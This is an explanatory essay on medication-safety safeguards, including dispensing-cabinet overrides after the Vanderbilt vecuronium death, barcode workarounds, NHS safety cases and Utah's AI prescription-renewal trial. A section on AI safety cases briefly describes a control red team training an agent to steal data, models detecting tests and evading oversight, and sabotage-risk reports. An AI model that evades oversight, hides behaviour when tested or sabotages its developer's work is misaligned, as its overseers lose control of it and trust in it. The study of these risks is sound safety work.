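On December 26, 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center took the wrong drug from a dispensing cabinet and injected it into Charlene Murphey, a patient waiting for a scan. Murphey died early the next morning. The nurse had used the cabinet's override, which lets staff withdraw a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed an order for it. Federal inspectors visited the hospital ten months later to investigate a complaint. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) contains their findings and the hospital's reply.

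### From the order to the injection

Murphey was 75 and recovering from a bleed in the brain. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, to help her through the scan. The order went into the system at 2:47 pm and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. The safeguards had worked so far, and the correct drug was available in the cabinet under Murphey's name.

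RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, was helping colleagues across the unit and training a new nurse. She looked for Versed under Murphey's name and didn't find it, perhaps because the cabinet listed it by its generic name, midazolam. At 2:59 she switched to the override, typed "VE" and chose the first result, vecuronium. The search showed generic names by default, so Versed wasn't on the screen. Vecuronium, which hospitals give to patients on ventilators, paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious.

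The pharmacist's review couldn't stop this, because the override didn't require an order for the drug. Hospital policy allowed staff to skip the review only if waiting would harm the patient, and a red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders, but the nurse decided whether the case qualified. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Automated Dispensing Cabinet (ADC) Safety* (2019) calls the warning too vague and argues that the cabinet should have required the nurse to confirm that the patient was intubated. Murphey was awake and had no breathing tube, and a nurse who thinks she is fetching a sedative would probably wonder why she had to confirm that the patient had one.

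The vial also had a warning on its red top, "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT", and it held a powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught told the inspectors that she read the mixing instructions on the back and didn't recheck the name. She then put the vial in a bag and wrote "Versed" on the bag.

The hospital's policy on dangerous drugs called for an independent double check where the electronic record prompted two people to sign. Vaught gave the injection without scanning it into the record, so presumably no prompt appeared. She couldn't easily have scanned it, because the hospital had not yet installed barcode scanning in radiology, which was next on its list. A scan would have shown that vecuronium didn't match the order for midazolam.

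The last safeguard was to monitor the patient, which can save someone even if nobody knows the drug is wrong. Radiology's nurses had declined to give the sedative because Murphey would need monitoring, but a technician told the inspectors that Murphey's ward nurse said she didn't need to be monitored. Vaught left after the injection. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show whether she was breathing, and they thought she had closed her eyes because of the light. Perhaps half an hour passed before a transporter found her unresponsive. The hospital's medication policies didn't explain how, or how often, to monitor a patient after a dose.

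### The conviction and the argument about hiding errors

A colleague noticed the name on the vial later that afternoon. Vaught immediately told the doctors treating Murphey and filed an incident report. The hospital fired her in January. The inspectors faulted the hospital for not reporting the death to the state. The medical examiner's office told the inspectors that when the hospital called, it mentioned only a possible medication error and described it as hearsay. The office declined the case, and the death certificate listed the brain bleed as the cause.

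Police arrested Vaught in 2019, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. According to Consultant360's *Legal Pearls*, prosecutors argued that she had overridden a safety system, picked the first drug starting with "VE" and ignored warning signs such as the vial's cap. She faced up to eight years in prison. In May the judge sentenced her to three years' probation, with a provision allowing the court to dismiss the conviction later. According to The Hospitalist, the judge said that Vaught had "no sustained intent to violate the law" and would never practise nursing again.

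Hundreds of health workers rallied outside the courthouse. They warned that treating such mistakes as crimes would lead to more deaths, according to Associated Press' *Ex-nurse sentenced to probation in patient medication death*. The reasoning is that staff who fear prison will hide their errors, and a hospital can't fix problems it never hears about. A fall in reporting would be hard to measure, since incident reports already catch few errors. But the reports staff do file can explain how an error happened, which a count of errors can't.

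Vaught's arrest did not stop everyone from reporting errors with cabinet searches. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* identified seven more cases since the arrest in which staff typed three or fewer letters and took out the wrong drug. In one, reported within weeks of the arrest, someone confused the same two drugs as Vaught. All seven came from confidential reports to ISMP, though, which is an outside body with no power to punish the people who report to it.

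The argument for prosecution is that someone who passes this many warnings has made more than an ordinary slip, and that the threat of punishment makes others more careful. Vaught didn't know she had the wrong drug, so the threat could only have worked by making her read the vial. The hospital had already changed its cabinets in 2018, after its own review and the federal inspection, so the threat didn't prompt that change either.

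### Longer searches and fewer override drugs

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list on March 1, 2018, but kept rocuronium, a faster-acting paralysing drug that it uses for emergency intubation. In November a pharmacist showed the inspectors that typing "RO", as a nurse looking for the antibiotic Rocephin would, still brought up rocuronium and opened its drawer.

The hospital closed that gap later in the month. Staff now had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find any of its four paralysing drugs by override, and the screen displayed a warning that the patient must be ventilated. This is a good safeguard because nobody looking for a sedative or an antibiotic would type "PARA", though it would work less well in Britain, where paracetamol is a common painkiller. The hospital also promised to review independent double checks for these drugs every month until compliance reached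 100%. If the reviews rely on signatures, they can't show that the checks were independent, and in Sydney hardly any of the required checks were done independently.

ISMP has recommended since 2019 that cabinets require at least five letters in an override search. The two largest manufacturers, Omnicell and BD, agreed to make this possible. According to KFF Health News, Omnicell's update left the feature off, so its cabinets still accepted a single letter by default. BD raised the minimum on its Pyxis cabinets to three letters in 2019 and planned to make five the default in 2022. But ISMP's 2024 *Call to Action* notes that hospitals have to configure the longer searches themselves on both makes, and may need a software update first.

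The table shows how many opening letters some pairs of names share. The first three pairs come from reported errors. ISMP uses the others as examples.

| Names | Letters in common | Do five letters separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Versed and vecuronium | 2 | Yes |
| Ephedrine and epinephrine | 2 | Yes |
| Ketamine and ketorolac | 3 | Yes |
| Metformin and metronidazole | 3 | Yes |
| Hydroxyzine and hydroxychloroquine | 7 | No |
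| Phenobarbital and phenobarbital with belladonna | 13 | No |

The ephedrine error happened at Asante, an Oregon health system that then began requiring five letters in drug name searches. *Using name overlap analysis to understand medication name search safety* (Flynn, Mieure and Myers, 2024) tested 20,020 randomly generated lists of drug names and found that isolating a single name could take from 3 to 29 keystrokes. ISMP now sees the five-letter rule as a stopgap. It wants cabinets to require more letters until only one name matches, which would take four letters for ketamine and eight for hydroxyzine if the cabinet held only the drugs in the table.

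Requiring more letters in a search doesn't solve the problem of brand names. If Vaught had needed to type three letters, "VER" would have ruled out vecuronium, but in a cabinet that lists generic names it could have brought up verapamil, a heart drug. Typing "VERSE" would have found nothing, and she might then have remembered to search for midazolam or called the pharmacy. A cabinet that listed both brand and generic names would have shown her the right drug.

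There is little direct evidence on how many errors the longer searches prevent. Michael Cohen, ISMP's president emeritus, told KFF Health News that requiring five letters would almost entirely eliminate this kind of error, because few cabinets hold two drugs whose names share their first five letters. His prediction is plausible for most cabinets, but it is based on the drug names they stock, and nobody has confirmed it by counting errors before and after the change.

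### When the override becomes routine

Hospitals often judge their use of overrides by the share of withdrawals that involve one. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* (Said, Joosub and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 1.9% over three months at a Saudi hospital whose limit was 5%. A review of all 664 overrides found that 34% had no doctor's order, another 32% had a verbal order that staff hadn't documented, and 11% involved orders that weren't urgent. Only three overrides met every requirement, and 35 (about 5%) involved errors that nobody had recognised. The hospital could have had more than twice as many overrides and still stayed within its limit, so meeting the limit shows very little about safety.

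Overrides also cause problems where emergencies are less common. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysed 583 reported events from 2013 and 2014 that involved an override, about three quarters of them at dispensing cabinets. Ordinary medical and surgical wards were the most common setting, while intensive care units and emergency departments accounted for less than a quarter of the events. Ordinary wards have more patients, so the figures don't show that an override is riskier there, but they suggest that many overrides had little to do with emergencies.

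Even in an emergency department, the override may save no time. At one children's hospital, nurses withdrew drugs by override about four minutes after the doctor entered the prescription. Pharmacists also took about four minutes to verify it, and the child typically got the drug four minutes after that. In Nashville, the pharmacist had verified the prescription ten minutes before Vaught used the override.

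*Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives to Reduce Medication Overrides* followed a surgical intensive care unit at a veterans' hospital for 60 weeks as it tried three measures to reduce overrides. The monthly override rate fell from 7.63% to 2.90%. Teaching nurses one to one had a clear effect. Introducing an override list had no significant effect, and restricting nurses' access significantly reduced overrides only for fentanyl infusions. The teaching may have left less for the other measures to achieve. The study didn't measure errors, so it can't show whether patients were safer.

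### Scanner workarounds and dismissed alerts

Staff bypass barcode scanners as well as cabinets. In *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles (2008) observed nurses, interviewed staff, took part in one hospital's analysis of how scanning could fail, and examined logs of overridden alerts. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medicines.

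Workarounds that scan the wrong thing are harder to detect than those that skip a scan. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead of the wristbands. The software then checked the drug against the copied barcode, which might not belong to the patient in the bed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who couldn't scan a smudged label, so she copied the drug's code from the ordering system and pasted it in. The software compared the order with itself and found a match. Technicians at the Brigham had used a paste function in the same way.

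Most of the causes lay in how hospitals had set up the work. Medicines arrived with no barcode, with several, or with a label covering the barcode. Nurses sometimes had to wake a patient to scan a wristband before starting an intravenous drug. Letting the patient sleep is a reasonable choice for that patient and almost always turns out fine, which makes it easy to repeat. Patient Safety Solutions cites a 2021 observational study that found such problems were still widespread, and nurses in the Rotterdam study rarely scanned wristbands.

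Doctors dismiss a much larger share of the alerts that appear when they prescribe, including warnings about drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which prescribers overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. The share of overrides that expert reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good alerts or that the software produces many bad ones.

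False alarms make it hard to do better. Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who dismisses all 100 will be right 95 times, much like the checker in Wisconsin's test that could pass by approving everything. Reading each alert properly might take 20 seconds, so finding one real danger would take nearly seven minutes. Doctors learn from experience that the next alert probably doesn't matter, and they stop reading closely, though few decide to ignore alerts altogether. This habit is usually called alert fatigue, and people who approve an AI agent's requests can develop it too.

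Adding another warning can therefore make the existing ones less effective. Hospitals can do more by removing alerts that staff nearly always dismiss for good reason and by fixing labels that won't scan. An override is then more likely to mean something unusual is happening, and a supervisor has some chance of reviewing each one.

### A locked cabinet can also kill

Abolishing the override could prevent fatal overrides, but some patients would die waiting for a drug. Drug Topics' *Which Emergency Medications Should Be Stocked in Automated Dispensing Cabinets* describes a study of 3,634 emergency calls for adults and 374 for children. Staff took many drugs from emergency trays or ward supplies. When a drug wasn't there, they got it from a cabinet about 80% of the time for adults and 84% for children, and otherwise mostly from the central pharmacy.

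Requiring nurses to type more letters of a drug's name can cause delays. Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, told KFF Health News that so many nurses misspelled tranexamic acid, which helps stop bleeding, that it posted the correct spelling at its cabinets. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, spent almost 20 minutes trying to get Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, from a cabinet that required five letters, because she had left out the hyphen. Lehner thought hospitals should isolate dangerous drugs such as vecuronium instead of making every drug harder to find. Ballad kept the five-letter search, partly because its nurses were overstretched and more likely to make mistakes.

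Whether to allow an override depends on the drug. Let u be the share of a drug's override withdrawals that are truly urgent, and d the chance that a delay kills an urgent patient. Let e be the share of withdrawals made by mistake that a pharmacist's review would have stopped, and k the chance that such a mistake kills. The override saves more lives than it costs if:

u × d > e × k

If, to use invented figures, 80% of rocuronium withdrawals are urgent and a delay kills 2% of those patients, the override saves 160 lives per 10,000 withdrawals. If 0.5% of withdrawals are mistakes and half of those are fatal, the override also causes 25 deaths, so the hospital should keep it. Vecuronium does the same job more slowly, so once rocuronium is in the same cabinet, removing vecuronium from the override list delays almost nobody. Then d is close to zero, and even a very rare mistake justifies removing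 it. Vanderbilt's decision to remove one drug and keep the other, which the inspectors questioned, makes sense on this reasoning.

But 25 deaths is still a lot, and the hospital can reduce that number without giving up the override. The "PARA" search lowers e and takes an experienced nurse no extra time. ISMP also recommends that cabinets prompt the nurse to pick a reason for needing a high-alert drug from a short list, or to indicate whether the patient is on a ventilator. Answering takes a second or two in a real emergency, and a nurse who has the wrong drug on the screen may find that none of the answers fits her patient.

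## Written safety cases in the NHS and in AI development

NHS England, which runs the country's health service, expects two written safety cases when a hospital buys software that could affect patients. The maker writes one under a standard called DCB0129, and the hospital writes the other under DCB0160. They have to be separate because the maker doesn't know how a particular hospital will use the software, and the hospital can't inspect how the maker built it.

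### The English standards

Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient, with the causes, the controls and the remaining risk. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, says the log must track each hazard from detection to monitoring. The safety case report then presents the argument, based on the log, that the system is safe enough to release or switch on.

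The log gives each hazard a rating from a risk matrix. This is the usual NHS example:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Major" covers the death of one patient and "catastrophic" the deaths of several. A rating of 1 is acceptable, and so is a 2 if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. For a 4 or 5, the organisation must reduce the risk before going ahead. The matrix defines likelihood in words such as "possible", not numbers.

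The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. Health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the guidance is "legally required". Parliament has since created a duty to comply with standards of this kind, in force since July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the two standards.

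That revision is under way. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* invited comments from June 29 to September 11, 2026. Beforehand, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and thought no existing standard could replace them. They also thought that enforcement was too weak and that the standards didn't cover AI adequately. The standards suit software that a company designs, builds and delivers once, but most developers now release small changes continuously.

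### What happened with infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration tried something similar for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of problems with pumps, some involving deaths. In December 2014, its final guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* asked makers to include an assurance case, essentially a safety case, when they applied to sell a new or changed pump.

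A professional body for medical equipment then published advice on writing these cases, but the FDA didn't extend the request to medical devices in general. Pumps with safety cases can still be faulty. The FDA cleared Baxter's Novum IQ large-volume pump in 2024, and in 2025 Baxter warned hospitals that the pump could deliver too little of a drug. The FDA doesn't publish the full applications, so outsiders can't tell whether Baxter missed the fault in its safety case or included it and underestimated the risk. Good evidence on whether pumps became safer after 2014 is also hard to find, partly because the FDA tightened its other demands at the same time.

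### A wrongly coded pack, worked through

Suppose a hospital's robot stores whole packs and staff load 100,000 of them a year. Its stock includes 1 mg and 5 mg tablets of warfarin, a blood thinner. If the robot's records list a 5 mg pack as 1 mg, a patient who should take three 1 mg tablets a day gets 15 mg instead of 3 mg, and could bleed to death. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for two from the Brigham.

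The hazard has three main causes: someone picks the wrong item from a list when a pack won't scan, the drug file has a wrong entry, or an opened box holds a strip of another medicine.

| Cause | Wrong packs a year without the control | Control | Evidence for the control | Wrong packs a year with it, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice from a list | 5 | The robot refuses any pack it can't scan | It refused all 300 unreadable packs in a test, so it accepts at most 1% | 0.05 |
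| Bad entry in the drug file | 40 | A second person scans the first pack of each new product and compares the screen with the box | Staff caught 27 of 30 planted bad entries, so they catch at least 76% | 9.6 |
| Wrong strip in an opened box | 2 | Staff keep opened boxes out of the robot | An inspection of 300 packs from the robot found none opened, so at most 1% are | 1 |

The limits in the table are 95% bounds, like the earlier ones for robots with no recorded errors. The figure of 40 assumes one bad entry a year, which affects 40 packs before anyone notices. The hospital used to load 2,000 opened boxes a year, of which one in 1,000 held the wrong strip. The inspection can't rule out that staff still load 1,000 a year, so the control may only have halved the problem.

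The last column adds up to about 11 wrong packs a year, which is pessimistic because all three controls are unlikely to be at their worst together. A person then checks each pack against the prescription. If the checker misses 21% of errors, as the Brigham's pharmacists did, about 2.2 wrong packs a year go undetected. At the Brigham, 23.5% of missed errors could have harmed a patient. The same rate here would mean about one potentially harmful pack every two years.

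The safety case for this hazard looks like this:

- Claim: on average, at most about two packs a year leave this pharmacy with the wrong medicine because of how someone loaded or coded them.
  - At most 11 wrong packs a year leave the robot.
    - The robot accepts at most 1% of packs it can't scan. Evidence: 300 refusals in 300 attempts.
    - Staff catch at least 76% of bad drug-file entries. Evidence: 27 of 30 planted entries.
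    - At most 1% of the robot's packs are opened boxes. Evidence: 300 inspected, none opened.
  - The final check catches about 79% of those packs. Evidence: the Brigham study, until this hospital has tested its own checkers.
  - Assumption: no other cause matters much.

The first piece of evidence would come from the robot's maker, under DCB0129, and the rest from the hospital, under DCB0160. The final check is probably the weakest part, because its evidence comes from another hospital and another kind of work. A checker who only reads the box can't find a wrong strip inside it. A second scan as packs leave the robot would hardly help, since it would look up the same bad entry in the drug file and read the same correct barcode on the opened box.

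An average of two packs a year is also misleading. Bad entries in the drug file account for nine tenths of the remaining risk, and each one affects 40 packs. If staff miss 24% of these entries, most years will have hardly any wrong packs, but about one year in four will have 40, of which the final check will miss about eight.

The rating depends on how the hospital describes the possible harm. One death is "major", which gives a 2 if the likelihood is "very low" and a 3 if it is "low". But eight wrong packs could kill more than one patient, which is "catastrophic" and gives a 4 if the likelihood is "low". The same evidence can support switching the robot on or keeping it off. The hospital would do better to reduce how many packs one bad entry can affect, for example by having the second person scan one pack from every delivery instead of only the first pack of a new product.

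NHS England's hazard log template has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", which are another source of disagreement. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) reports that users interpret these terms in many different ways. Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the standards, says the question always comes up. In this example, if initial risk means the risk with no controls at all, it is 47 wrong packs a year and the safety case can show a 95% reduction. If it takes into account a final check the hospital already had, it is about 10 packs and the reduction is 77%, though patients are equally safe either way.

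### Paperwork and confirmation

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The safety case was supposed to find dangers like the one that destroyed the aircraft, in which leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe. It listed a fire hazard in that part of the aircraft but wrongly rated it improbable. BAE presented the work as complete when it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The defence ministry's team didn't notice, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without checking properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had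 flown for over 30 years, so the people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself creates this problem. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, starting while they can still change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

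In the robot example, an author who wants the claim to be true might plant 30 bad entries that confuse antibiotics with laxatives, which anyone would catch. Someone trying to disprove the claim would mix up two strengths of warfarin in similar boxes, or check whether the robot still refuses unreadable packs when the network is down and staff run it by hand.

Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, says in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026) that in the NHS, organisations have reduced the standards to paperwork they complete to satisfy procurement. He still considers the standards the right instrument. He would give safety officers more time, authority and protection, involve patients, and connect digital incidents to the national system for learning from safety events.

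Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to read, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. In *Are 'Safety Cases' Working?* (2008), Tim Kelly, who developed a widely used notation for drawing safety arguments, had already described many of the same failings, including cases that exist only to justify a finished design. Defenders generally see these failings as signs of a badly written case. That is fair, but if competent companies often write bad cases, a regulator has to plan for that.

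Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) offer a more substantial reply in *Assurance 2.0*. They ask safety case authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to resolve each one or explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable. For the robot, the defeater "staff can load packs by hand when the network is down" would stay in the tree under the first control until someone had tested it. This makes Leveson's search for danger part of the safety case. It works only if the person looking for defeaters is free to find them, and a supplier's employee may not be if a sale depends on the result.

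### Safety cases for hospital care

Hospitals have also tried writing safety cases for care itself. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin, Lamé and colleagues, 2023) examines a British programme in which hospital teams wrote them for clinical pathways, such as how patients get their medicines. The study draws on 143 interviews and 13 of the finished cases.

Writing the safety cases helped teams find hazards that nobody had seen clearly before. But it took skills and time that hospitals lacked, and the teams couldn't fix many of the hazards, such as staff shortages. Even the board couldn't fix some of them. Senior managers also had to decide whether to spend money on a danger that a safety case predicted or on one that had already hurt someone. The study can't show whether the safety cases made the pathways safer.

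Sujan, Habli, Kelly and colleagues (2016) compared six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and concluded that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. This would reduce the pressure to confirm that a system is safe, but it would also make the safety case less useful to anyone deciding whether to let a hospital switch the system on.

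### How AI developers adopted the form

In 2024, researchers began proposing safety cases for the most capable general AI models. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. Later that year, researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute and elsewhere published a template for the first kind, applied to cyberattacks. The template breaks the claim that a model can't do serious damage into specific routes to harm, identifies the tasks a model would have to manage for each route, and uses test results on those tasks as evidence.

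The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, moved on to arguments for models that could do damage. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent used inside the company that built it. One team builds safeguards to stop the agent stealing data, and a second team trains the agent to steal as well as it can. If the safeguards hold against the second team's agent, they should also hold against the deployed agent, provided the second team was good enough and the test setting was no easier to protect than the real setting. This is close to what Leveson asked for, because the second team succeeds by proving the safety claim wrong.

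Companies have published real examples too. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or other important systems. It put the risk of a resulting catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with that conclusion but not all the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

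Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI have to produce something similar to a safety case, though the code does not always use that term. They have to explain why a model's most serious risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The worked hazard above could include such a condition, for example that the case would no longer hold if the pharmacy changed the supplier of its drug file.

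### Why a general model is harder than a robot

A pharmacy can list most of the ways its robot could send out a wrong pack, because the robot does one job in one room. The assumption at the bottom of the robot's claim tree, that no other cause matters much, is much harder to defend for a general model, which may both write software and answer questions about warfarin. Developers deal with this by limiting the claim to a few very serious harms, such as help with biological weapons. That makes the argument manageable but leaves out most of what could go wrong in a hospital, so a hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records still needs its own safety case.

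The evidence for an AI agent is also harder to interpret than the evidence for a dispensing robot. When the robot rejects 300 unreadable packs, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and has good reason to expect it to reject the next one. Nobody can yet explain a language model's behaviour in that much detail, so its safety case relies mostly on tests, which are weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested.

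An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability also holds only until models gain that ability. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested whether models could get around oversight and reason about their own circumstances, and found no concerning levels of either in the models of that time. That is good evidence about those models, but it can't support the same claim about a much more capable successor. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. It added stronger safeguards and had to argue that they were good enough, which takes more evidence than showing that the model lacks the ability.

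Finally, an AI developer can't learn much about catastrophes from past accidents. A hospital that underestimates how many of its drug-file entries are wrong will find out within a few years and can correct the number, but a developer that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may find out only when one happens, and may not get a chance to correct the estimate. For smaller harms, AI companies have an advantage over hospitals because they can log millions of an agent's actions and check the safety case against them.

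### What the UK commission said about responsibility

A safety case also needs someone who is accountable for it. In September 2025 the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. The commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people, and its report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on September 10, 2026.

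The National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to state which risk controls each side will supply. It warned that frontline staff could otherwise be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also asked the health department to work with healthcare organisations to ensure patients have access to redress when AI-assisted care falls below a reasonable standard.

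The warning about staff has a good basis. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan, Porter and seven colleagues, 2024) argues that clinicians who merely approve an AI system's advice can end up legally to blame for it, without understanding or controlling how the system reached it. The AI can't take the blame itself because it has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes. In Nashville, the nurse was convicted, although the hospital had chosen how its cabinets worked.

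When responsibility is shared, each party may rely on another to have done the checking, as some of the paired nurses in Westbrook's simulation seemed to. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's health safety investigator, says that managing AI's risks isn't any one organisation's responsibility, but it also welcomes "clear lines of accountability". Responsibility can be both shared and clear if each control has one named owner. In the robot example, the maker would be responsible for ensuring that the robot refuses unreadable packs, and the hospital would be responsible for the drug file. A contract for an AI agent would also have to specify who repeats the tests when the maker changes the model, and who can switch the agent off in the meantime.

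MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also proposes staged authorisation to deal with those changes, and compares it to the L-plates of learner drivers. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller approval through its performance with real patients. Monitoring would continue for as long as anyone used it. A safety case would therefore keep receiving evidence after the first approval, and that evidence can overturn its claim. The model will also be used with some patients before the evidence is complete, so the early limits on its use have to be tight enough to make that acceptable.

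The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the regulator promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation next year on how to classify them. For now, pharmacists have little guidance. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, notes that *The Pharmaceutical Journal* had called more than 18 months earlier for clarity about health professionals' responsibilities when using AI.

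## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, which offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. Most pharmacy machines only confirm that a medicine is the one the prescriber ordered, but Doctronic's system also has to assess whether the patient should still be taking it.

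A refill is a further supply that the prescription already allows, so a pharmacist can hand it over. Once the refills run out, a licensed prescriber has to renew the prescription. Mello (2026) argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the trial deserves analysis rather than dismissal. Many patients can't easily reach or afford a doctor, doctors aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email, and many prescriptions for chronic conditions hardly change over time.

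### From the request to the pharmacy

The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out each step. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The patient opens a free account, proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. At first, the software only compares records. It reads the drug and dose, checks that the name matches and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

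The chatbot then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to Doctronic's doctors.

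Suppose a doctor stopped a patient's apixaban, a blood thinner, last week after a stomach bleed. The bottle is genuine, the name matches, and the pharmacy records may still list the prescription as active. The system will detect the problem only if the patient mentions it or truthfully answers the right question from the chatbot.

The system can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid painkiller. It can renew only drugs on an approved list, which originally had 192 entries. Most of the drugs treat common conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure and depression, but the list also includes apixaban and other drugs that can cause serious bleeding.

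### The rules Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax state rules for a limited trial if the agency that enforces them agrees. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the contract. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules. Privacy law and federal law still apply, and patients can still sue.

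The division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the system approves, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order". The doctor may be accountable in a malpractice suit, but the contract largely removes the threat of professional discipline. Once renewals go out without prior review, the named doctor could become what Lawton and colleagues call a liability sink, blamed for a decision she never saw.

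Doctronic's terms of service also stated that the company couldn't be liable for malpractice, and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the state's current FAQ, companies in these trials can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either buy malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

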